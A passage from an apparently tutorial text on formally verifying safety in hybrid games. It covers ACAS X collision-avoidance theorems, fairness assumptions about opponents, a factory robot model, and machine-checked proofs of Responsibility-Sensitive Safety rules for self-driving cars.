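Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining safeable advisories. An advisory is safeable if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe. In the formula, ε is the fixed time until the system can issue the next advisory. The current advisory must prevent a near collision for ε seconds. After that, some follow-up advisory must be safe forever, starting from the worst position and speed the ownship could have reached.

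At 40,000 feet with ε = 10 seconds, "do not descend" meets both conditions. Ten seconds later the aircraft are still 30,000 feet apart, the ownship is at worst flying level, and a climb will keep it safe. ACAS X can repeat this mild advisory until the distance is about 16,050 feet, when ten more seconds of level flight would leave just enough room for the climb. If it can issue a new advisory every second, it can delay the climb until about 7,050 feet.

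### An upper limit on the response

The follow-up advisory may be a reversal, which tells a climbing pilot to descend. Whether a reversal works depends on how high the ownship has climbed by then. The earlier models limit only how weakly the pilot may respond, so they put no upper bound on that height. Jeannin and colleagues therefore add upper limits on acceleration (a_up, typically g/2) and climb rate (v_up, typically 10,000 feet per minute).

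While the pilot follows a climb advisory, the ownship now stays in a band between a lowest and a highest path. The follow-up advisory is a stronger climb if the intruder is below the band and a descent if it is above. In both cases, the worst starting point is the edge of the band nearest the intruder.

Cleaveland and colleagues first add a manoeuvring intruder to a bounded-time game, in which an advisory has to prevent a near collision for only ε seconds. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety after that, because it is vacuously true if no safe advisory is left.

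The upper limit makes this intruder harder to deal with. Since a_i can lie anywhere between −c and c, the relative acceleration a_o − a_i can be as low as a_o − c and as high as a_o + c. Until the ownship reaches its target rate, both extremes have to stay between a_lo and a_up. The ownship's choice must therefore satisfy

a_lo + c ≤ a_o ≤ a_up − c.

The intruder takes c off both ends of the range, so some choice remains only if 2c ≤ a_up − a_lo. With a_lo = g/4 and a_up = g/2, the difference is g/4, and c can be at most g/8:

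| Intruder's limit c | Accelerations open to the ownship |
|---|---|
| 0 | g/4 to g/2 |
| g/16 | 5g/16 to 7g/16 |
| g/8 | Exactly 3g/8 |
| More than g/8 | None |

The same calculation gives a limit of g/12 for strengthened advisories, where a_lo is g/3. The final game, which covers safeable advisories, requires a_up > a_lo + 2c, so c must be strictly less than g/8.

An acceleration of g/8 changes an aircraft's climb rate by about 240 feet per minute every second. ACAS X assumes that a pilot who obeys an advisory accelerates at least twice that much. So at the usual values, the final theorem does not cover encounters in which the intruder's pilot is also following an advisory. This is a serious gap, because many intruders carry a collision avoidance system too.

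The gap comes from the value of a_up more than from the aircraft. In the game without an upper limit, an ownship capable of g/2 could handle an intruder with c = g/4. The same ownship can do so in the final game if a_up is more than 3g/4. It still needs to accelerate at only g/2, because a_up limits its acceleration relative to the intruder. But a larger a_up widens the band. Starting from level flight, the highest path after five seconds is about 300 feet up instead of 200, so a reversal has more height to undo and fewer advisories are safeable.

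In the proof's strategy, the ownship accelerates at a_lo + c while the relative climb rate is below the target, stops accelerating while it is between the target and v_up, and accelerates downwards at c while it is above v_up. In the middle range, no fixed acceleration can keep the relative climb rate steady, because the intruder may change its own acceleration at any time. The proof therefore relies on an alert as soon as the rate reaches either end of that range, and on a pilot who responds at once.

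### Estimating the intruder's acceleration

Planning for c in every encounter is more cautious than necessary if most intruders manoeuvre gently. In the games with an upper limit, the ownship therefore estimates a bound c_o on the intruder's acceleration before it chooses a_o. If the intruder then picks an acceleration outside the range from −c_o to c_o, the aircraft do not move until the intruder picks again or the ownship revises c_o.

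Cleaveland and colleagues describe several ways to use this bound. The ownship can set c_o = c, which requires no communication between the pilots. It can also choose a smaller c_o and change its strategy when it detects that the intruder has exceeded that value. Alternatively, the two pilots can agree on a bound, or the ownship can announce one that the intruder must respect.

A smaller bound on the opponent's acceleration makes the ownship's task easier. If c is g/8 but we can assume the opponent stays within g/16, the ownship needs to accelerate at only 5g/16 instead of 3g/8, and it can choose from a range of accelerations.

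The difficulty is making sure the intruder stays within the bound. ACAS X does not track acceleration, so it would have to infer a violation from changes in the intruder's velocity. That takes time, and the real intruder keeps moving meanwhile, whereas in the game the motion stops. An agreement between pilots makes detection unnecessary, but only if both keep to it.

The game allows an unreasonably low bound, because it requires only that c_o is not negative. Angel could set c_o = 0, which leaves the intruder no acceleration that passes the test, and win for that reason alone. The strategy in the proof sets c_o = c, and the theorem's practical value depends on this choice. Anyone who uses a smaller bound has to justify it by other means.

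### The final theorem and its limits

The final game combines safeable advisories with an intruder that can climb and descend. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the ownship can always avoid a near collision if every advisory is safeable. When one advisory expires, another safeable one is available, so the proof extends to encounters of any length.

They checked all seven of their theorems with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems and games:

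| An advisory must prevent a near collision | The intruder can | Proof steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | Only fly straight | 163 | 18 s |
| Forever | Climb and descend | 196 | 35 s |
| Forever | Change course | 242 | 35 s |
| For ε seconds | Only fly straight | 540 | 112 s |
| For ε seconds | Climb and descend | 724 | 319 s |
| Until a safe follow-up takes over | Only fly straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
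| Until a safe follow-up takes over | Climb and descend | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

The step counts are only a rough guide, because the same theorem can have many proofs. The last proof is shorter than the one before it partly because its authors had learned from it. Even so, the table suggests that allowing follow-up advisories added far more work than letting the intruder manoeuvre.

None of the theorems covers an intruder that changes both its course and its vertical acceleration. The horizontal game also requires advisories that are safe forever, which causes early alerts. Cleaveland and colleagues leave a safeable version of this game and an ownship that can turn to future work. They assume that there is only one intruder and that the ownship knows all positions and velocities exactly.

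The games also leave out the pilot's reaction time, which Jeannin and colleagues included for a straight-flying intruder. ACAS X allows a pilot five seconds to respond to a first advisory. In the worst case, she spends those seconds accelerating the wrong way. In the example, doing so at g/2 leaves the ownship 200 feet too low and descending at 80 feet per second. If she then follows the advisory, the ownship takes about 45 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, compared with 5.6 seconds if she responds at once. The distance needed rises from one nautical mile to more than seven. Few pilots would react that badly, but even an ordinary delay would require more distance than the games do.

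A final question is whether ACAS X issues only safeable advisories. The last theorem guarantees that a follow-up advisory exists, but not that ACAS X can issue it, because the follow-up may require any climb rate and the system's strongest climb advisory is 2,500 feet per minute. Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with a version of the ACAS X table and found advisories that conflicted with their theorem. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for a manoeuvring intruder.

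## When does it help to assume that the opponent is fair?

Under a fairness assumption, an opponent that faces the same choice again and again must sometimes pick each available option. Unlike a limit on acceleration, this doesn't take away any of the opponent's moves. For example, if pedestrians at the busy footpath have to leave enough of it clear from time to time, the delivery robot can wait for such a moment and cross safely.

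Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness*, define fairness for games with finitely many positions. They mark some of the opponent's moves as live. If there is a live move from position p to position q, every fair play satisfies

□◇p → □◇(p ∧ ○q),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ○ means "next". In words, if the play returns to p infinitely often, the opponent moves from p to q infinitely often. One of their examples is a robot waiting at a narrow passage. It can assume that the other robots will eventually clear the passage if they all have distant goals to reach.

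A fair opponent is less predictable than a random one. An opponent that chooses at random between left and right will almost surely pick left twice in a row at some point. A fair opponent may alternate forever, so a controller that needs two lefts in a row may never get them.

### The filibuster game

Platzer uses the name "filibuster" for the game that illustrated determinacy earlier:

⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)\*⟩ x = 0.

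From x = 1, Demon wins by choosing 1 every time, because Angel has to stop eventually. In his lecture notes, Platzer explains that Angel controls the repetition, so it is Angel's fault if the game never ends.

Fairness shifts that responsibility to Demon. Angel can now repeat the loop until x is 0 and then stop. Demon could prevent this only by choosing 1 in infinitely many rounds and never choosing 0, which fairness forbids. Angel therefore wins from every state.

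The strategy works because Angel can look at x before deciding whether to stop. *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera* (Quesel and Platzer, 2012) uses a different game logic, in which the player who controls a loop must announce the number of rounds in advance. Under that rule, even a fair Demon wins from x = 1, because it can choose 0 as often as fairness requires and still choose 1 in the last round.

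### Limiting the number of refusals

No test in dGL can enforce fairness directly. A test looks at the game after finitely many rounds, and Demon could always choose 0 in the next one. A modeller can instead count the refusals and limit how many may occur in a row:

```
⟨ n := 0;
  ( (x := 0; n := 0)  ∩
    (x := 1; n := n + 1; (?(n ≤ N))^d)
  )^* ⟩  x = 0
```

The counter n goes up by one whenever Demon refuses by choosing 1, and returns to zero whenever Demon chooses 0. If N is 3, Demon can refuse three times in a row, but a fourth refusal fails the test and loses the game. Angel therefore wins within four rounds, or N + 1 rounds in general. The proof uses the number of refusals left, N − n, which falls by one with each refusal and cannot fall forever.

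Demon can always pass the test by choosing 0, so the proof is not vacuous. It would be vacuous if the modeller left out the first option, for example because the counter stands for a door that is locked. Demon would then run out of refusals, and Angel would win even though the door never opens.

A bound on refusals also gives a deadline. If each round takes at most 10 seconds, Angel reaches the goal within 40 seconds when N is 3. Plain fairness gives no deadline, so the delivery robot might wait a year. A modeller who doesn't know a bound can let Demon choose one by writing (N := \*)^d before the loop. Angel still wins, because any number Demon picks is finite, but how long it will take isn't known in advance.

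### Which kind of fairness?

*Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) compares many definitions of fairness. Under weak fairness, an option that stays available must eventually occur. Under strong fairness, an option must eventually occur even if it is sometimes unavailable, as long as it keeps becoming available again.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters when two robots share a narrow passage. Suppose one robot repeatedly drives through, leaves, and enters again before the other gets a turn. The waiting robot can enter each time the passage clears, but only briefly. Weak fairness allows this to continue forever, whereas strong fairness guarantees the waiting robot a turn.

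In a hybrid game, a running clock or a draining battery can prevent any state from occurring twice. A definition of fairness that applies only to states visited infinitely often then places no constraint on the opponent. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's general definition avoids this by grouping moves into tasks, so "open the gate" can be a single task whatever the time or battery level.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner also warn that most fairness assumptions are too strong for many applications and that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) recommends the weaker assumptions that a system will eventually act if it can, and that any component will eventually act if nothing stops it. These assumptions do not help in the filibuster game, because Demon acts in every round but makes the same choice each time. Anyone who assumes that Demon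 will choose differently needs a reason specific to that opponent, such as the distant goals of the robots in the passage.

### Why fairness does not prevent collisions

The faster pursuer from the earlier example catches the controller's vehicle within 10 seconds. Suppose the pursuer is fair and must brake infinitely often. It can still drive at full speed for 10 seconds, cause the collision and do all its braking afterwards.

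The same argument applies to every game in which the controller only has to avoid collisions. A collision happens after finitely many moves, and van Glabbeek and Höfner accept a fairness assumption only if every finite sequence of moves can continue as a fair run. With live moves, the opponent can continue fairly from any point, whatever the controller does, by taking the live moves at each position in turn, so the controller cannot win by forcing it to be unfair. If an unfair opponent can cause a collision, a fair one can therefore make the same moves up to the collision. This means that a strategy that is safe against every fair opponent is also safe against every unfair one with the same available moves, and fairness does not enlarge the winning region.

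This also limits the damage if the fairness assumption is false. The delivery robot needs fairness only to reach the other side, so if the path never clears, the robot gets stuck but doesn't hit anyone.

Fairness can help when the controller has to reach a goal safely, but only if it can wait safely. In Banerjee and colleagues' algorithm, the controller can rely on a live move at one of the opponent's positions if that move leads closer to the goal and none of the opponent's other moves there leads out of the region where the controller can keep trying. In their example with nine positions, two are goals and one is unsafe. The controller wins from three positions against an unrestricted opponent and from six against a fair one. It still loses from the unsafe position and from two others, because the opponent can get from those two to the unsafe one in at most two moves, before fairness has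 any effect.

A bound on refusals can prevent collisions because it restricts what the opponent can do in finitely many moves. Suppose a robot is waiting at a closed door while a cleaning machine approaches from 20 metres away at 1 m/s. The opponent decides every five seconds, starting now, whether to open the door. Under plain fairness, the door may stay shut until the machine arrives. If the opponent can refuse at most twice in a row, the door opens within 10 seconds and the robot has at least 10 seconds to leave. But if that bound is wrong, the machine may hit the robot.

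### Stopping time

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite amount of time. If the first round lasts half a second and each later round lasts half as long as the one before, the play never gets past one second. A model that allows such plays may let a player win by keeping time from advancing past some point. For example, a controller could avoid a danger that arises after four seconds by making infinitely many moves before then.

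Platzer's rules exclude this in dGL, because every loop has to end. Every continuous movement must also have a finite duration. In the game

⟨((x′ = 1)^d; x := 0)\*⟩ x = 0,

Demon decides how long x grows before Angel can benefit from the reset to 0. Demon can delay Angel's victory for any finite time but not forever, so Angel wins.

Other models allow infinite plays and need a separate rule. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), both players secretly propose an action and a delay, and the proposal with the shorter delay takes effect. A player is blameless if its own proposals take effect only finitely often. To win, a player must

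- reach its goal, if time goes on forever, or
- be blameless, if time stops.

Earlier rules had worked less well. One required a player to reach its goal even if the other player stopped time, so an opponent could win by stopping time just before the goal came within reach. Another let blameless players win even if time went on, so an idle opponent could win even when the controller reached its goal and won too.

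In one of de Alfaro and colleagues' games, a clock starts at zero, and the controller can reach its goal whenever the clock shows a time strictly between 0 and 1. The opponent can reset the clock at any moment. The controller proposes to move after half a second. If the opponent resets the clock first, the controller proposes a quarter of a second, then an eighth, and so on. If one of these proposals takes effect, the controller reaches its goal. Otherwise, the opponent has interrupted all of them within a total of one second. The controller still wins, because the opponent has stopped time.

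This strategy requires a controller that can react arbitrarily fast. If the controller needs at least 0.1 seconds to act, an opponent that resets the clock every 0.05 seconds can keep it from ever acting while still letting time advance.

Both players can also be to blame for stopping the clock, for instance if they take turns acting with no delay. Neither wins such a play, so timed games are not determined in the way that hybrid games are. This blame concerns only the clock, so deciding who is at fault for a collision requires other rules.

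### A robot in a factory

Quesel and Platzer studied a factory robot that has to reach a goal safely, although its surroundings may interfere. The robot starts in the corner of a rectangular site and must never hit the walls. It also has to leave a zone around its starting point within ε time units, because other machines may enter the zone after that.

The factory has two conveyor belts, one along the x-axis and one along the y-axis. When a belt switches on under the robot, it instantly adds c_x or c_y to the robot's speed in that direction. The robot can accelerate or brake at up to A = 2. The factory also controls how long each round lasts, up to ε, and how many rounds there are.

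The robot can leave the zone under its own power, so the proof needs no fairness assumption. It does need several limits on the factory:

| Limit on the factory | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each belt switches on at most once | The factory could switch a belt on many times with no time in between and give the robot any speed |
| The belts add at most a known speed | The robot could not tell how much room it needs to brake |
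| The x-belt moves away from the starting wall | The belt could push the robot into that wall at once |
| A round lasts at most ε | The factory could leave the robot accelerating until it hits a wall |

The site must also be large enough. On the 10-by-10 site that Quesel and Platzer verified, their condition for the x-direction is

(c_x + 8ε)² ≤ 28,

and the zone must be shorter than ε² in that direction. Since c_x is positive, ε has to be less than about 0.66, which makes the zone shorter than 0.44 on a site 10 units long.

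The robot needs this room because it cannot choose exactly when to stop accelerating. Suppose ε is 0.5, c_x is 1 and the zone is 0.2 long. A robot accelerating as hard as it can from rest leaves the zone after about 0.45 time units. The factory can end the first round after 0.44, when the robot is still just inside. The robot then has to keep accelerating, and the factory can make the next round last 0.5. If the belt also switches on at the start of that round, the robot reaches a speed of 2.88 and comes to rest about 3.5 units from where it started.

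The invariant reserves enough room for such cases. Let v be the robot's speed in the x-direction, including the belt's push if that is still to come, and let s = 2ε − t be the longest time it may still accelerate. It covers vs + ½As² while accelerating and (v + As)²/(2A) while braking, so until it has left the zone it must be at least

v²/(2A) + 2vs + As²

from the far wall.

The robot has to be out of the zone only if the clock has reached ε, so the factory cannot win by ending the game early. The factory announces the number of rounds in advance, so the robot could in principle break a rule and recover before the last round. The proof does not rely on this, because its invariant holds after every round.

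Quesel and Platzer checked two theorems with KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X. The first, that the robot can stay inside the site, took 2,471 proof steps. The second adds the deadline but covers only movement along the x-axis. It took 375,079 steps, 1,673 of which had to be done by hand. They argue that the strategies for the two theorems are compatible and that the robot can therefore meet all its requirements, but they did not verify the combined two-dimensional game in KeYmaera.

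## What can be proved if other drivers follow traffic rules?

Unlike fairness, traffic rules apply at every moment, so they can exclude moves that cause a crash. In the pursuit game, for example, a rule against tailgating would stop the pursuer from driving at full speed until it hits the vehicle ahead.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical version of such rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from a car in the middle of a busy motorway. It cannot escape if the cars around it close in, so it has no winning strategy against drivers who may do anything. Human drivers live with this risk by making reasonable assumptions about one another. The law gives them a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable care not to harm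 others.

RSS interprets this duty through five common-sense rules:

- Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see well.
- Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing another.

RSS defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter. If two cars are closer than that, the situation is dangerous, and each car must make a proper response, such as braking.

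The rules also have to let traffic flow. If the duty of care allowed a car to change lanes only when nobody else would have to slow down, the car would block traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that interpretation.

### The safe following distance

Suppose a car with speed v_r follows a car with speed v_f in a single lane, and neither reverses. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rules allow. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops.

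A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The safe distance is therefore

d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊,

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. For two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the terms are:

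| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it brakes | 30 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating | 1.5 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) | Its braking distance from the speed it has reached, 33 m/s | 136.1 m |
| −v_f²/(2b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car more room | −56.3 m |

The total is about 111 metres. If the front car could stop at once, the last term would be zero and the rear car would have to stay about 168 metres back. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a front car hit by a comet. RSS excludes this case, because a rear car that allowed for it would have to treat every moving car as stationary.

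The limit b_max is an assumption about the front car's behaviour, so the rear car may rely on it even if the front car's brakes can exceed it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set this limit and the other parameters, since a higher b_max makes the assumption safer but the driving more defensive.

Much of the 111 metres allows for the rear car's own behaviour. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s² and kept a steady speed during the response time, 30 metres would be enough. The larger distance lets it brake gently and covers anything it might do before it responds, so Demon in effect controls both cars for the first second. With the shorter response time (0.3 seconds) and lower acceleration (2 m/s²) that Hasuo gives as an example, the distance falls to about 70 metres.

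### Why the rear car stops in time

The proof is easiest to follow by comparing where the two cars would stop. If x_r and x_f are their positions, these stopping points are

s_r = x_r + v_r²/(2b_min) and s_f = x_f + v_f²/(2b_max).

If the distance is safe when the front car starts to brake, s_r is still behind s_f at the end of the response time. From then on, the rear car brakes at b_min or more, so s_r cannot move forwards. The front car brakes at b_max or less, so s_f cannot move backwards. The rear car's stopping point therefore stays behind the front car's.

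To hit the front car, the rear car would have to be moving at least as fast at the moment of contact. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, it would then need at least as much distance to stop, so s_r could not be behind s_f. This contradiction rules out a collision.

The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max is needed because the formula can otherwise give too short a distance. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s. With no response time, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. Yet the rear car gains about 3.1 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it needs at least that much room.

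Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to extend the argument to a drive of any length. A car at rest may not set off while the situation is dangerous, so every drive begins at a safe distance. No collision can happen until the distance becomes unsafe. The rear car then starts its proper response, which prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe distance before setting off again. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next.

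A car with several others around it calculates its response to each separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require it to speed up. If they required a front car to accelerate whenever another car approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

### Neighbouring lanes and oncoming cars

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it. RSS therefore defines a second, sideways safe distance. During the response time, both cars may accelerate towards each other sideways up to a fixed limit, and afterwards they must brake sideways. A small margin μ must remain between them, because no car holds a perfectly straight line. With a one-second response time and limits of 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, a car that starts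 with no sideways speed can drift up to 12.5 centimetres, so two such cars need 25 centimetres plus μ between them.

A situation is dangerous only if the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. When a car catches up with another in its own lane, the distance along the road became unsafe last, so the rear car has to brake. When a car cuts in just ahead of another, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so both cars have to stop moving sideways towards each other. The car that was staying in its lane already meets this requirement, so only the car cutting in has to change its behaviour.

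When two cars drive towards each other, each may accelerate during the response time and must then brake, so the safe distance is the sum of the distances both cars need to stop. With the values used above and both cars travelling at 15 m/s, each needs 57 metres, so the safe distance is 114 metres. RSS can also require a car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than one on the correct side.

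If every car on such a road always responds properly, no two of them ever collide. The proof again takes the dangerous periods one by one and shows that in each, the responses either restore a safe distance or stop the cars from approaching each other in at least one direction. Curved roads need no separate proof, because RSS measures positions along and across the lane as if it were straight.

### Right of way

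At a junction, a car approaching from a side road moves quickly across the main road's direction of travel. Under the sideways rule, drivers on the main road would have to slow down for it even if it faced a stop sign. RSS therefore gives one route priority over the other.

The distance is safe as long as the car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other route. With the same values as above, a car on the side road at 10 m/s needs about 33 metres to stop. If it comes closer than that and no other exception applies, it has to brake, while cars on the main road can drive on normally. The car on the side road may also merge in front of a car on the main road if that car has enough room to brake behind it. Without this exception, it might never leave the side road in heavy traffic.

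A green light gives a car priority, but it doesn't permit the car to hit somebody stuck in the junction. The car must stop if it is far enough away to do so.

The same definitions cover pedestrians, with different parameters. A person standing in a residential street may start walking in any direction but is expected to stop in an emergency. With a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, she moves at most 50 centimetres. A car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her starting point. Someone running at 10 km/h needs about 5 metres by the same formula, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state roughly 15.

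These assumptions make it possible to drive near people. RSS assumes that a pedestrian will stop after half a second of inattention, whereas the delivery robot had to allow for a pedestrian walking into its path for six seconds. When a car has a green light near a crossing, RSS even assumes that people on the pavement will stay there. If somebody steps out when it is too late to brake, the car may hit them, but it is not responsible under RSS.

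### Who is responsible for a crash?

Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation that preceded it. If the cars could see each other, one or both are responsible, because proper responses by both would have prevented the collision.

Suppose a building blocks a driver's view of the main road she wants to turn onto. If she had to allow for a hidden car approaching at any speed, she could never turn. RSS lets her assume a maximum speed for cars she can't see, but she must approach slowly enough to respond to any hidden car that keeps to this limit.

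RSS also lets drivers assume that hidden cars respond properly to one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why with an example of three cars on a motorway. The first has stopped, the second swerves around it at the last moment, and the third, whose driver could not see the stopped car, runs into it. To prevent this crash without relying on the other drivers, the third driver would have to stay her full stopping distance behind the second car. At 30 m/s, that is 45 metres even with hard braking of 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people commonly drive closer than that.

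Both drivers in this crash may have followed the rules. The driver who swerved broke one by getting too close to the stationary car, but she was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear who is responsible in such a case. But they prove that no collision can happen if all road users follow the rules, even when some road users are hidden from view. If the driver who swerved had kept a safe distance, she could have stopped behind the stationary car, and the driver behind her could have stopped too.

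### If only one car follows the rules

The proof for the following distance needs very little from the front car. It must not reverse or brake harder than b_max, but its driver can otherwise ignore RSS completely. In other encounters, a car that follows the rules depends much more on the other driver:

| Other car | Who has to respond | What our car can guarantee alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in the same lane | Our car | It will not hit the other car |
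| Behind in the same lane | The other car | Nothing |
| Alongside and moving closer | The other car, if ours is holding its line | Nothing |
| Oncoming in the same lane | Both | Nothing |
| Approaching a junction without priority | The other car | Nothing |

In the first row, our car has a robust guarantee against every front car that respects the two limits. In the other rows, it has only a blame-based guarantee, meaning that a crash is still possible but would not be our car's fault.

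Under the fifth rule, when another car fails to respond properly, our car must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. RSS makes this precise by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration, unless that would bring it to a stop first. Our car then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, ends at a safe distance, stays within fixed limits on acceleration, and does not conflict with the proper response to any third car. If one exists, our car must carry it out.

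For example, suppose our car is travelling at 30 m/s and another car cuts in 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s. If our car immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 17.5 metres after 2.5 seconds and then grows. After about 4.2 seconds, our car has slowed enough for the distance to be safe again. Our car must therefore brake, even though the other driver created the danger.

This duty comes with no guarantee, because the manoeuvre may fail if the other car does not continue as expected, for instance if it brakes as well. The phrase "without causing another" also has a narrow meaning. RSS allows any car to brake at up to b_max, so our car has to brake even if somebody is following too closely. If that driver then hits it from behind, RSS holds the tailgater responsible for the second crash.

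### Machine-checked proofs

The original proofs are short arguments on paper. Hasuo warns that mistakes are easy to imagine in such proofs, especially when the driving situations are complex. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, therefore checked the rules for a single lane with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the ACAS X proofs. In the notation used here, their model for two cars driving in the same direction is:

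```
x_r ≤ x_f ∧ d ≤ x_f − x_r  →
  ⟨ ( ( ((?(d ≤ x_f − x_r))^d; drive freely)
        ∩ ((?(d ≥ x_f − x_r))^d; respond properly) );
      t := 0;
      (x_r′ = v_r, v_r′ = a_r, x_f′ = v_f, v_f′ = a_f, t′ = 1
         & t ≤ ρ ∧ v_r ≥ 0 ∧ v_f ≥ 0)^d
    )^× ⟩  x_r ≤ x_f
```

If the distance is safe, each car may choose any acceleration between −b_max and a. If it is unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or more, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. A stationary car may stay where it is. The cars move for at most ρ seconds, the response time, before the next decision.

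Demon makes every choice in this model, including the rear car's, so the theorem covers every rear car that follows the rules. The ACAS X theorem for a manoeuvring intruder is weaker in this respect because it shows only that the pilot has some safe choice.

Strauss and Mitsch prove a similar theorem for oncoming cars, both of which have to brake. They also prove that neither safe distance can be any smaller, because if the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. A rear car that starts closer might still stop in time if it brakes harder than b_min.

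Two formulas in the paper contain errors. The distance for cars driving in the same direction lacks the factor ρ² in its second term, which makes it too short if the response time is longer than one second. In the rule for dangerous situations, the front car's limit lacks a minus sign, so the rule as printed makes a moving front car accelerate when it should be free to brake. These are probably misprints, since the text describes the intended rule, but anyone who wants to rely on the theorems should check the proof files.

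Strauss and Mitsch use a tool called ModelPlex to check whether a real car behaves like the model. ModelPlex derives monitors, which compare measurements from the car with what the model allows and raise an alarm if they disagree. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to brake, and the monitor raised an alarm at that moment. The rear car could still have avoided the collision by responding properly, but its faulty controller carried on and the car hit the one in front.

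The monitor also checks the front car's acceleration, so it can detect when that car brakes harder than b_max. The theorem no longer applies at that point, and an alarm does not give the rear car the extra distance it needs.

Strauss and Mitsch also translate their models into Python programs and prove that the translation preserves safety, provided the computer's arithmetic is exact. They leave sideways movement to future work. A car has to stop before changing between forwards and reverse, which keeps the two single-lane models separate, but it can change its sideways direction without stopping.

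In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff give another machine-checked proof, in which each car is a separate process. They use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL with a theory of processes that run in parallel and synchronise at certain moments. A global process, which they call a demon, sets how much time passes before the cars next observe one another. Each car then picks one of the accelerations that its driving strategy allows.

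Their main result is that cars in a lane never collide if they all follow RSS. They report that they corrected and generalised the original argument, and that some of their variants need smaller safe distances. They also state what the result takes for granted:

- Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others.
- A car's chosen acceleration stays constant until its next choice, with no outside disturbance.
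- No car mistakes one road user for another.
- All drivers follow the same strategy.
- All cars stay on their lanes.

Because of the fourth assumption, this theorem applies only to traffic in which everyone follows the traffic rules. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem for cars driving in the same direction assumes less about the front car, only that it stays within acceleration limits and does not reverse.

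### From single rules to a whole journey

Hasuo treats each RSS rule as a condition that a car can check immediately, paired with a response that is safe if the condition holds when the response begins. He proves that a car never collides if, at every moment, some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the paired condition held. Engineers therefore need a rule for every situation that may arise on a journey. Hasuo expects this to take enormous effort, because there are so many situations and each rule needs its own proof.

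Proving that a self-driving car always follows the rules is also hard, because its software usually contains machine learning. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS avoids part of this problem by treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. Engineers can then add a simple supervisor that lets the complex software drive as long as an RSS condition holds and switches to the proper response when the condition is about to fail. The safety proof then depends only on the supervisor and the response. In situations that no rule covers, the complex software operates without a safety guarantee.

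A car that obeys all these rules may still not get where it needs to go. For example, a car that has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away, could avoid every collision by staying in its lane, but it would drive past the place. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, whose rules guarantee that the car both arrives and stays safe.

The method relies on a logic called dFHL, which extends a standard logic for computer programs with differential equations. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its basic statement,

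{A} α {B} : S.

This means that if A is true at the start, the manoeuvre α ends, B is true afterwards, and S is true throughout. For a car, B is the goal and S is the absence of collisions. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition the next one requires, engineers can join their proofs. They can therefore split a difficult task into stages and work backwards from the goal.

In the pull-over task, the last stage is to stop at the right place. At 10 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 metres, so the car must reach the hard shoulder at least that far ahead. If each of the two lane changes takes four seconds, or 40 metres, the car must start the first one at least 92.5 metres before its destination. It also needs safe distances from the cars in each lane it enters, and it may have to speed up or slow down first to reach a gap. The starting condition for the whole task combines these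 requirements.

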